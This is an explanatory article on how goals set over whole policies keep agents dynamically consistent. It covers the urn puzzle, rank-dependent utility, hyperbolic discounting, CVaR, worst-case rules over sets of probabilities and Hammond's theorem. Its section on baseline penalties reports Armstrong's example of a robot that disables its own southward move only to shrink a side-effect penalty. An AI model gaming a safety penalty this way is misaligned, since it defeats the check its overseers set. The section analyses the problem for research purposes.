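# Specifying AI goals over policies so that they stay dynamically consistent

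## What does it mean to set a goal over policies?

A goal over policies ranks complete rules for acting, whereas a more familiar kind of goal ranks the single acts open to an agent at one moment. The idea comes up in the theory of dynamic choice, the part of decision theory that studies sequences of decisions, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. In both fields, an agent can settle on the plan it ranks best, meet nothing it had not allowed for, and still find partway through that its own standard now favours a different course. If the agent is an AI system, anyone who inspected its plan in advance then knows less than they thought about what it will do. One possible remedy is to set the goal over whole policies once, at the start.

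### Trees, policies and prospects

Decision theorists draw a sequence of decisions as a tree. At choice nodes the agent picks a branch, at chance nodes each branch has some probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A small tree is enough to show the difficulty. With probability 0.89, the agent gets one million dollars without making a choice. With probability 0.11, it chooses between one million dollars for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

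The payoffs come from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with one of the first versions that turn the puzzle into a planning problem. Raiffa imagined an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 the agent announces what it would choose if it drew a white ball. It draws at 9.00, and if the ball is white, it makes its actual choice at 9.05, which can differ from the one it announced.

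A policy, or plan, specifies what the agent does after every history it might encounter. The urn problem has only one choice node, so it has two deterministic policies: take the sure million after a white ball, or take the gamble. A trajectory is one full run from start to end, such as "white ball, gamble, five million". Every policy yields a prospect, which is a probability distribution over outcomes and can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities along each path. The policy of gambling gives five million with probability 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, nothing with probability 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01, and one million with probability 0.89. The policy of taking the million gives one million with certainty.

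Comparing policies only by their prospects assumes that only the final probabilities matter, regardless of how many stages produced them. Decision theorists call this assumption "reduction".

### Scoring a prospect

To score prospects, an agent needs a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome. Let nothing be worth 0, one million dollars 1, and five million 2. The standard score is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

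EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The policy of gambling scores 0.01 × 0 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, and the policy of taking the million scores 1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore plans to gamble. If it draws a white ball, it still prefers to gamble, because gambling then scores 20/11, or about 1.82, while taking the million scores 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its classic foundation in 1944. If an agent's preferences satisfy their four axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value reproduces those preferences. Three of the axioms require that the agent can compare any two prospects, that its preferences are transitive, and that whenever it ranks one prospect between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth axiom, independence, is the one in dispute here. The Stanford Encyclopedia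 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states that an agent satisfies independence if, for every third prospect L₃ and every p above zero, it ranks L₁ at least as high as L₂ exactly when it ranks "L₁ with probability p, otherwise L₃" at least as high as "L₂ with probability p, otherwise L₃". In the urn example, this means that the prize for drawing an orange ball makes no difference to what the agent plans to do after drawing a white one.

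Most people's choices break the axiom. When they choose between the two policies' prospects as plain lotteries, most take the certain million. If the 0.89 chance of a million that both options share becomes a 0.89 chance of nothing, most switch to the gamble. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts makes expected utility agree with both choices.

Rank-dependent utility can accommodate them. John Quiggin proposed a theory of this type in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later generalised it and defended it as a theory of rational choice. To apply it, order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The score is then

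RDU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is certain of getting at least the worst outcome, so that outcome's utility counts in full. Each further step up in utility is multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that far. The risk function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size, and a gain with a 10% chance counts for a hundredth. Such an agent is cautious in that it gives most weight to what it is nearly sure of getting.

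### One formula, two answers

The agent with r(p) = p² can apply the formula before the draw or after a white ball is drawn. The table gives all four scores.

| When the agent judges | Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Plan to take the sure million | a certain 1 | 1 |
| Before the draw | Plan to gamble | 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.0100 | 0.9901 |
| After a white ball | Take the sure million | a certain 1 | 1 |
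| After a white ball | Gamble | 0 + (10/11)² × 1 + (10/11)² × 1 | about 1.65 |

Before the draw, the agent slightly prefers a plan to take the sure million if the ball is white, but after a white ball is drawn, it strongly prefers the gamble. Its utilities and risk function haven't changed, and its plan already accounted for a white ball.

The reversal comes from the weights. At the start, gambling lowers the chance of at least one million from 1 to 0.99, which subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 from its value. It also gives a 0.10 chance of the step up to five million, which adds only 0.10² = 0.01. After a white ball, gambling lowers the chance of at least one million from 1 to 10/11, which subtracts about 0.17, but it also gives a 10/11 chance of the step up to five million, which adds about 0.83.

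The agent's plan also depends on the prize behind the orange balls. If there is no prize there, the plan to gamble scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 and the plan to take the million scores 0.11² = 0.0121. The agent then plans to gamble, and after a white ball it gambles. An observer who watched the agent only in this second tree would see no fault in its planning.

An agent that reapplies the formula after the white ball is drawn has a step-wise objective, a scoring rule that it applies at each decision to whatever can still happen. An agent with a policy-level goal instead uses the formula once, before the draw, to rank the two policies, and keeps that ranking. A policy-level goal ranks whole policies by the distribution over trajectories that each produces, judged from one fixed starting point. Both agents use the same formula and have the same attitude to risk, but they differ in when they apply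 the formula and what they apply it to.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the difference between a goal over policies and a step-wise objective is easy to overlook. The designer attaches a reward to each step, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a constant factor per step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines an objective as anything that ranks all the policies available in an environment, and by that definition the expected sum is already a goal over policies. It also works as a step-wise objective, because an agent that maximises the expected sum of the remaining rewards at every step follows a policy that was best from the start. Designers who use these sums therefore don't need to say which of the two they mean.

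Designers who use objectives other than expected sums of rewards have to specify what the goal scores. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen ways to write an objective down. Some reward single steps, some score complete trajectories and average the scores, and others score the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces. Rank-dependent utility requires the full distribution because the weight of an outcome depends on how likely the better outcomes are. Researchers on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning make a similar choice between measuring risk over whole episodes and measuring it at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, warn that with a fixed risk measure at each step, the actions an agent selects in different states need not be consistent with one another. The resulting policy can be poor even by the agent's own attitude to risk.

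### Consistency and separability

An agent is dynamically consistent if the continuation it ranks best in advance is still the one it ranks best when the time comes to carry it out. Changes of mind caused by unforeseen news or a slip do not violate this requirement. The rank-dependent agent at the urn does violate it if it evaluates its options afresh after the draw. Risk attitudes are only one source of dynamic inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who plan to save for retirement but prefer to spend as each payday approaches.

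Separability is the condition that a choice depends only on what can still be reached. A separable agent chooses the same way at a choice node if everything before that node is removed and the rest is presented as a new problem. Many decision theorists call this condition consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. The step-wise agent satisfies it, since after a white ball it ignores the orange balls. An agent with a policy-level goal violates it. After a white ball, this agent still ranks the sure million first because it compares whole policies, including the 0.89 chance of a million that can no longer occur. It would have gambled if it had faced the same two options with no urn beforehand. The agent gives up separability to stay dynamically consistent.

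Both a system of preferences and a policy can be called "consistent". Authors have used the terms loosely, but Moghimi and Ku separate them. They call a preference system dynamically consistent if, whenever the agent will later rank one prospect at least as high as another no matter what it learns in the meantime, it already ranks that prospect at least as high now. They call a policy time-consistent if, at each later time, what remains of it is still optimal by the preferences that apply then.

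Consistent preferences guarantee a time-consistent policy only when there is a single best policy. If several policies tie for best, one of them can later stop being optimal. For example, an agent might score a prospect only by its worst outcome. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing; if it lands tails, the agent chooses between one million and five million. Before the toss, both policies have the same worst outcome, nothing, so they tie and "take one million" is optimal. After tails, it is no longer optimal, even though the agent's preferences only went from a tie to a strict preference and never reversed. Moghimi and Ku explain that to make sure every optimal policy stays optimal, the preferences must satisfy a stricter condition, under which a strict preference later implies a strict preference now. The worst-case agent fails that condition. In the urn example, the step-wise agent's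 preferences do reverse, and its single best policy stops being best.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent's response to a coming preference reversal depends on whether it foresees the reversal and whether it acts on its earlier or later judgement. A naive chooser starts on the plan that now looks best without foreseeing that it will later depart from it. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best option given them. A resolute chooser picks the best whole plan at the start and carries it out even if a different choice looks better later.

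Lotito illustrates the three kinds of chooser with an example from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a person considers trying an addictive drug. The person's first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become addicted. Once they start, however, they will prefer to continue. The naive chooser starts, intending to stop, but becomes addicted. The sophisticated chooser foresees that they won't stop, rules out that plan, and never starts. The resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned.

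At the urn, the naive chooser plans at 8.55 to take the sure million, and it scores that plan at 1. If the ball is white, it gambles at 9.05 instead, so from the start it actually faced the prospect it had scored at 0.9901. The sophisticated chooser knows at 8.55 that it will gamble. It has no earlier move that would prevent this, so it plans to gamble and ends up with the same 0.9901, but without the mistaken forecast. The resolute chooser plans to take the million and does so.

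An extra option separates the naive chooser from the sophisticated one. Suppose that before the draw the agent can pay to have the gamble removed, and that paying lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.005. The sophisticated chooser pays, because a certain 0.995 beats 0.9901. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Ulysses reasons the same way when he chooses to be tied to the mast before his ship reaches the sirens. He accepts some humiliation because he predicts that he would otherwise stay on their island. The naive chooser expects to decline the gamble anyway, so it keeps its money, but then it gambles. The resolute chooser also keeps its money, because it correctly expects to take the million without help, and it gets the full score of 1.

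Edward McClennen, the philosopher who worked out resolute choice, classified naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers by the condition each gives up. Naive choosers give up dynamic consistency, and if they have certain preferences, a trader can exploit the gap between what they plan and what they do. Resolute choosers give up separability. Sophisticated choosers give up reduction, which requires ranking policies by their prospects alone. If the sophisticated agent at the urn could pick once and for all between the two prospects, it would take the certain million. But inside the tree it rejects the policy that yields that prospect, because it does not believe it would follow the policy.

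The resolute chooser does best when judged by the standard of 8.55. At 9.05, holding a white ball, it rejects an option that would score 1.65 if the same formula were applied again at that point, and accepts one that would score 1. A policy-level goal gives it a ranking under which this choice is right. The agent might still not act on that ranking, because it could rank whole policies at 8.55 and then re-evaluate its options at 9.05.

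## Why do objectives applied afresh at each step overturn earlier plans?

An agent that maximises expected utility and discounts exponentially, by the same factor for every step of delay, can re-evaluate its plans without harm. This depends on one fact about averages and one about discount factors. If either fails to hold for an objective, the agent can reverse its earlier plans.

### Why expected utility does not reverse

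The fact about averages is the law of iterated expectations: an overall average equals the average of the conditional averages. If the agent will receive one of n pieces of news, F₁ to Fₙ, then

E[U] = P(F₁) E[U | F₁] + … + P(Fₙ) E[U | Fₙ]

Suppose two policies differ only in what the agent does after F₁. The other terms cancel when the agent compares the policies, so the gap between them before the news is P(F₁) times the gap after it. Since P(F₁) is positive, the two gaps have the same sign. For the expected-utility maximiser at the urn, gambling leads by 9/11 after a white ball and by 0.11 × 9/11 = 0.09 before the draw.

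Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, trace the dynamic consistency of expected utility to this law. The cancelling terms also explain how dynamic consistency is linked to the axioms. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, postulate P2 resembles independence. Under P2, if two acts have the same result in some event, their ranking does not depend on what that result is. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, argues that once preferences violate P2, reversals are the norm rather than a pathology.

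An agent that discounts exponentially gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. When one step passes, every remaining reward is one step closer, so every weight grows by the same factor, 1/γ. The ratios between the weights don't change, so the agent ranks the remaining plans in the same order as before.

### Discounting by distance

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens with other weights. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period, with no uncertainty. The best plan makes λ(t)u′(t) equal on all dates, where λ(t) is the weight on date t and u′(t) is the gain from consuming slightly more on that date. Otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption from one date to another. If the person plans again at a later date τ, the weights become λ(t − τ), and the new best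 plan makes λ(t − τ)u′(t) equal on all the remaining dates. The two conditions select the same plan for every τ only if λ falls at a constant proportional rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which is exponential discounting.

The reversals come from weights that depend on how far away a date is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on September 26. A person might value it highly because September 26 is their birthday, and that reason applies equally in March and in August. But if they give it a low weight because it is months away, the weight will rise as the day approaches.

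Hyperbolic discounting, a common alternative to exponential discounting, gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + κt). Suppose κ is 0.2 and the agent must choose between 100 dollars in 100 days and 110 dollars in 101 days.

| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of the 110 dollars, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100/21 ≈ 4.76 | 110/21.2 ≈ 5.19 |
| 5 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 |
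| 0 | 100 | 110/1.2 ≈ 91.67 |

The agent plans to wait for the larger sum. It keeps that preference for 95 days, is indifferent when the smaller sum is five days away, and prefers the smaller sum from then on. When the smaller sum is 100 days away, one more day of delay reduces a payment's value by less than 1%. On the day the smaller sum is due, one more day reduces it by about 17%, which the extra ten dollars can't offset. An exponential discounter would apply the same discount factor to each day of delay. If that factor were above 10/11, the agent would always choose to wait, and if it were lower, the agent would always take the 100 dollars.

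*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) generalises Strotz's result to agents that may use a different list of weights at every step. It proves that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each step k, its weights on the remaining dates are its original weights multiplied by a single positive constant. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant cannot change a ranking, so this condition is enough for consistency. To show that it is also necessary, the proof uses a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at a later date, with sizes set so that the original weights make the agent indifferent. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at step k, so the ratio of the two weights must be unchanged. This holds for every pair of remaining dates, so all the weights must have been multiplied by the same constant.

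If an agent applies the same list of weights at every step, counting from the present, only exponential discounting passes this test. But any list passes if the agent ties the weights to calendar dates and never changes them. If the hyperbolic discounter fixed its weights on day 0, then on day 100 it would still compare 100/21 with 110/21.2 and wait for the 110 dollars. It would then have a policy-level goal without having changed its attitude to delay.

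A sliding planning horizon is another form of discounting by distance. The agent gives full weight to the next H steps and none to anything later. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where this leads to the worst possible result. The agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize grows while it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If H is 2, the agent at the first step sees prizes of 1/2 and 2/3, so it plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At the second step it sees 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step, because the 4/5 available one step later would be worth only 0.72 to it.

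An agent that foresees its own delays does better. If it expects to wait at the third step, waiting at the second would push the prize beyond its horizon, so it collects 2/3 at the second step. However, Lattimore and Hutter point out that this reasoning has two stable solutions of different value, one in which the agent would collect at even steps and one in which it would collect at odd steps.

A horizon that ends on a fixed date avoids this problem because the agent's weights stay attached to dates. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. Board-game programs often do look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that the loss is small when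 the weights are almost proportional from step to step, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights, for instance, do little damage.

### Weighting outcomes by rank or by tail

Risk-sensitive objectives can overturn earlier plans even when all the rewards arrive at the same moment. When the agent learns that one branch of the tree has dropped out, the probabilities of the remaining outcomes all grow by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. But in rank-dependent utility, the weight on outcome xᵢ is r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁), where Pᵢ is the chance of xᵢ or better and Pᵢ₊₁ is the chance of something better, including outcomes on branches that may later drop out. Once those branches have dropped out, the remaining weights keep their old proportions in every tree only if r(p) = p, which is expected utility. At the urn, the proportions changed, and this overturned the plan to take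 the sure million.

Other rules depend only on the bad tail of the distribution. The most widely used is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the agent cares about the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting 5 without making a choice. Otherwise it reaches a second stage, where it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

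At the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach the second stage. The gamble's average there is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, which beats 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second stage and applies the same rule again, it considers only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, a loss of 2, so it takes the 0 instead. According to *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), such reversals happen in general because the outcomes that make up the tail change from stage to stage.

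The law of iterated expectations has no counterpart for CVaR. In the example, the plan to gamble has an overall CVaR of 1.6. But if the agent first calculates a CVaR for each branch, it gets 5 and −2, and the CVaR of those two numbers is −2. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) derives CVaR's inconsistency from this mismatch, for a controller that must limit how far a system strays from a safe region.

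An agent can keep to its original judgement if it adjusts α as it goes. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a two-stage example in which the agent must raise α from 0.1 to 1.0 after reaching the later stage. The same adjustment works here. All the outcomes at the second stage belonged to the original worst tenth, so the agent should now average over all of them. It then gambles as planned, though an observer who saw only the second stage would think it was indifferent to risk.

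The alternative is to calculate CVaR stage by stage, working backwards from the end, and to use that nested figure from the start. The agent then never reverses its plans, but its caution compounds across stages. In the example, the nested score of −2 comes from an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the worst tenth of the worst tenth. The nested agent in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) says the nested approach can be much more conservative than a static risk measure, and is harder to interpret.

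The reversals can also cost money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) describes a trader who has sold an option and uses a static CVaR to decide how many shares to buy to cover the possible loss. The first purchase is right only if the trader follows the rest of the plan, but the plan is no longer optimal under the same measure at later steps. A trader who ignores this can set aside too little capital.

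### Choosing by the worst case over a set of probabilities

An agent that has no single probability for an event may consider a set of distributions possible and rank its options by their lowest expected utility across that set. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a simple case in which this rule overturns an earlier plan. The agent has to guess a hidden number Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. Before guessing, it will see another number X, which is also 0 or 1, but it doesn't know how X and Y are related.

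Before the agent sees X, its best plan is to guess that Y = 1 whatever X turns out to be. This plan has a 1/3 chance of being wrong under every distribution in the set. If the agent then sees X = 0, some of the distributions make Y = 1 certain and others make it impossible. Either guess is certain to be wrong under some distribution in the set, so the agent tosses a fair coin instead, which is wrong half the time. It does the same if it sees X = 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees.

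Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who picks the distribution. Guessing 1 is right throughout if the bookie must pick before X appears, while tossing a coin is right throughout if the bookie can wait to see X. An agent that reverses its plan has planned against the first bookie and then acted as if it faced the second. An agent with a policy-level goal plays against the first bookie throughout. The appropriate game depends on the source of the uncertainty, and Grünwald and Halpern note that in most practical situations nobody is trying to make the agent lose.

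Reversals disappear if the set of distributions is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the possible pieces of news from one member and the probabilities that follow each piece of news from any member, possibly a different one each time. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) illustrates this with a government that consults experts on whether the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, medium or high. All the experts give "low" a probability of 1/3, but they divide the other 2/3 between "medium" and "high" in every possible way. Policy f pays off if sensitivity is low or high, and policy g pays off if it is medium or high. Tomorrow the government will learn whether sensitivity is high. The table gives the lowest chance of a payoff.

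| When the government judges | Set of distributions | Policy f | Policy g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | The experts' own | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Tomorrow, after learning "not high" | The experts' own, updated | 1/3 | 0 |
| Today | The rectangular set | 1/3 | 0 |

Today g looks safer, because every expert gives it a 2/3 chance of success. An expert who thinks medium sensitivity is unlikely must think high sensitivity is likely, and g succeeds in both cases. If the government learns that sensitivity is not high, g can succeed only if sensitivity is medium. Some experts are now certain that it is low, so the government switches to f. If the government learns instead that sensitivity is high, both policies succeed. Policy f therefore looks at least as good as g after either piece of news, although g looked better before.

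To make the set rectangular, the government has to add new combinations of the experts' beliefs. One expert thinks "high" is impossible, and another thinks sensitivity is certainly low if it is not high. Together these beliefs make "low" certain, even though every expert puts it at 1/3. Once this combination is in the set, the worst case for g is already 0 today, so the government chooses f from the start and never changes its mind.

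This works because the worst case can now be calculated in stages. The agent can find the lowest expected utility after each possible piece of news, then find the worst probabilities for the news itself, and get the same result as searching for the worst distribution all at once. This restores a version of the law of iterated expectations. Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent that follows the worst-case rule at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each one by Bayes' rule.

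Rectangularity has a drawback, which they acknowledge. In their urn example, which has the same structure as the climate example, the enlarged set again removes the reversal only by changing the first choice, even though they consider the original choice intuitive. What must be added to the set also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the government were to learn first whether sensitivity is low, the experts' original set would already be rectangular and would need no additions. Even where no plan would reverse, taking the worst case stage by stage can give a more pessimistic assessment. In an inventory problem from *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013), the worst-case cost is 5 if the planner takes the worst case once, and √26, or about 5.1, if the planner takes it at each stage.

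In other settings a rectangular set is the natural choice. Epstein and Schneider consider a quantity that moves up or down by one at each step. The agent knows only that the chance of an upward move lies in some range around one half. If the chance at one step doesn't constrain the chance at the next, the set already includes every combination. The worst-case rule then causes no reversals, and the agent doesn't have to give up any knowledge to avoid them. The climate experts' set needed enlarging because their shared belief about "low" linked the chance of the news to what they would predict after it.

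### Penalties measured against a baseline

Some AI researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent causes side effects. To measure a side effect, the designer needs a baseline state to compare with the one the agent brings about. The agent may abandon its plan if this baseline changes. Suppose a robot has to shift a box to get through a doorway. It loses 1 point for leaving the box out of place and 0.1 for the effort of putting it back, so it plans to put it back. If it takes the current state as its baseline at every decision, it drops this plan once it has shifted the box. The box's new position now counts as the right one, so putting the box back would lose it 1.1 points. A robot that kept the initial state as its baseline would put the box back.

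Fixing the baseline does not solve the whole problem. Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* examines attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. In his example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. From n squares away, the ability to reach the red button is worth γⁿ. At each step, the penalty is the difference between this value after the robot's move and what it would have been if the robot had stood still.

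In a simple layout with Armstrong's distances, the blue button is eight squares east of the robot, and the red button is three squares south of the halfway point. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, comes within three, and ends seven squares away again. When the penalties are added up, most of the terms cancel, leaving γ³ − γ⁷ for the approach and the same for the retreat. If γ is 0.9 and the blue button is worth 2, the discounted reward is 2γ⁸, or 0.86, and the penalties total 0.50, so the robot's score is 0.36.

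Now suppose the robot first disables its ability to move south for the next twelve turns, without using up a turn. The fastest way to the red button would then be to walk four squares east, wait until the twelve turns are over, and go south, arriving after fifteen turns. The robot incurs a single penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.27. It can then walk to the blue button without further penalty, because at every point along the way the waiting time, not its position, determines how soon it could reach the red button. Its score rises to 0.59.

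The robot has no reason to go south, and it disables the move only to reduce its penalty. Armstrong shows that the initial state and the initial inaction baseline, which compares the robot with one that does nothing from the start, create a similar incentive. In both cases the comparison robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the real robot incurs a penalty of γⁿ − γ⁷ whenever it is n squares away and n is less than seven. On the direct route these penalties add up to 0.94, which is more than the reward, so the robot doesn't set out. If it could keep the red button seven turns away at all times, it would incur no penalty and would set out.

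Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward to restrict its own later choices. This definition covers more than reversals of plans. The robot plans from the start to disable its southward move and then walk east, and it never comes to prefer anything else. Its score is still an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties, as long as the description of its situation includes which moves it has disabled. The robot has an incentive to disable the move because the penalty depends on what the robot could do next. If the penalty depended only on where things are in the world, the robot would gain nothing by disabling a move it never meant to make.

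## Does consistency force an agent to maximise expected utility?

An agent that maximises expected utility and discounts at a constant rate has no reason to overturn its own plans. The converse, that an agent which never overturns its plans must be maximising expected utility, is a stronger claim. If it were true, a designer who wanted an agent to keep to its plans could give it only one kind of goal. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) proves a theorem that comes close to this claim, and decision theorists have argued about its premises ever since.

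### Hammond's premises

The theorem concerns rules that list one or more acceptable moves at every choice node of a decision tree. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) published a plain-language summary by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which Hammond endorsed.

The first of the three main premises is an unrestricted domain, which means that the rule covers every finite tree that can be built from the given outcomes. The second is that only achievable consequences matter. If two trees offer the same set of prospects, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same prospects in both, whatever their shapes. An agent that works through a tree must therefore end up with a prospect it would also have accepted if it had chosen directly from the set. The third is separability, which means that the agent ignores everything outside the remaining tree.

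Hammond called the menu condition "consequentialism" and separability "consistency". He does not assume dynamic consistency as a separate premise. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, explains that it holds by construction, because he looks only at what the agent does at each node and ignores what it earlier intended to do. A naive chooser still fails the menu condition, since abandoning its plans can lead it to a prospect it would have rejected from the menu.

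### Independence from a two-stage tree

Let L, M and N be any three prospects, and let p be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. With probability p, the agent reaches a node where it chooses between L and M. Otherwise it gets N. Its two policies yield "L with probability p, otherwise N" and "M with probability p, otherwise N".

Suppose the agent would accept L in a straight choice between L and M. By separability, it also accepts L at the node inside the tree, because the choice between L and M is the only one left there. Its behaviour in the whole tree can then yield the mixture with L. A straight choice between the two mixtures offers the same menu as the tree, so by the menu condition the agent must also accept the mixture with L in that choice.

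The converse also holds. If the agent accepts the mixture with L in a direct choice between the two mixtures, its behaviour in the tree must be able to produce that mixture, so it must accept L at the node, and therefore also when the node stands alone. The agent therefore ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranks the mixture with L at least as high as the mixture with M, which is the independence condition. The unrestricted domain guarantees that the necessary tree exists for every L, M, N and p. If p could be 0, both mixtures would be N, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any two prospects. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) excludes zero-probability branches to avoid this.

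In the urn example, L is the gamble, M and N are both a sure million, and p is 0.11. The agent with r(p) = p² ranks L above M but ranks the mixture of M and N above the mixture of L and N, so it must break one of the premises. It breaks separability if it is a resolute chooser and the menu condition if it is a naive or sophisticated one. In the latter case, it gambles in the tree although it would pick the certain million from a menu of the two mixtures.

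Similar trees rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent accepts L from a menu of L, M and N. In a tree where it can take N at once or go on to a choice between L and M, it must be able to reach L, so it must also accept L from the choice between L and M. By the same reasoning, it must accept L from a choice between L and N. An agent that preferred L to M, M to N and N to L could therefore accept none of the three, but it has to accept at least one.

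### What continuity adds

The premises so far imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, but they don't imply expected utility maximisation. Hammond describes an agent that faces three outcomes, which we can call a large prize, a small prize and a loss. It always picks the prospect with the lowest chance of the loss, and breaks ties by picking the one with the higher chance of the large prize. Mixing two prospects with the same third one shrinks every difference between them by the same factor, so their ranking never changes and the agent keeps to its plans in every tree. Yet no single utility function represents its preferences. It would choose the small prize over a gamble that has a one-in-a-billion chance of the loss and otherwise gives the large prize.

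Continuity, the assumption that small changes in probability can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, excludes this agent. The agent ranks the gamble below the sure small prize whenever the loss has any chance of happening, and above it when that chance is zero. The consistency premises alone therefore allow goals with strict priorities, but adding continuity rules them out and gives the ranking an expected-utility form.

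When the tree contains events without known probabilities, Hammond's premises also imply a version of the sure-thing principle, Savage's postulate P2. This rules out judging options by the worst case over a set of distributions. The principle still doesn't give each event a probability, because an agent that cares a lot about what happens if it rains can make the same choices as one that thinks rain is likely. Separating the two requires the further assumption that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state of the world.

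As Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments on Grilo's post, the theorem concerns how an observer can represent an agent's behaviour. It doesn't require the agent's own preferences to be complete, so the agent needn't compare every pair of options when it deliberates. An agent that found two options incomparable could accept either, just as it could if it found them equally good. But this defence doesn't cover an agent that would still accept either option after a small improvement to one of them. The representation would then treat the original and improved versions as equally good, which contradicts the agent's preference for the improvement.

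A proof also doesn't show that a rational agent must accept its premises. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument and formulates a related one in the style of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* also uses sequences of choices to defend independence.

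### Which premise to give up

Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sorts the replies to Hammond by which assumption they abandon. The most common reply, from the economist Mark Machina and from McClennen, is to abandon separability. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra abandon dynamic consistency and recommend sophisticated choice. Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak abandon reduction. The table applies each reply to the agent with r(p) = p².

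| Condition abandoned | Proposed by | What the agent does at the urn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Machina, McClennen | Plans to take the million and takes it | Its choice depends on prizes it can no longer win |
| Dynamic consistency | Karni and Safra | Foresees that it will gamble, and gambles | It gets a prospect worth 0.9901 when 1 was available |
| Reduction | Grant, Kajii and Polak | Plans to gamble and gambles | Its score depends on the number of stages |

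McClennen classed sophisticated choosers as giving up reduction rather than dynamic consistency, but the two labels describe the same behaviour.

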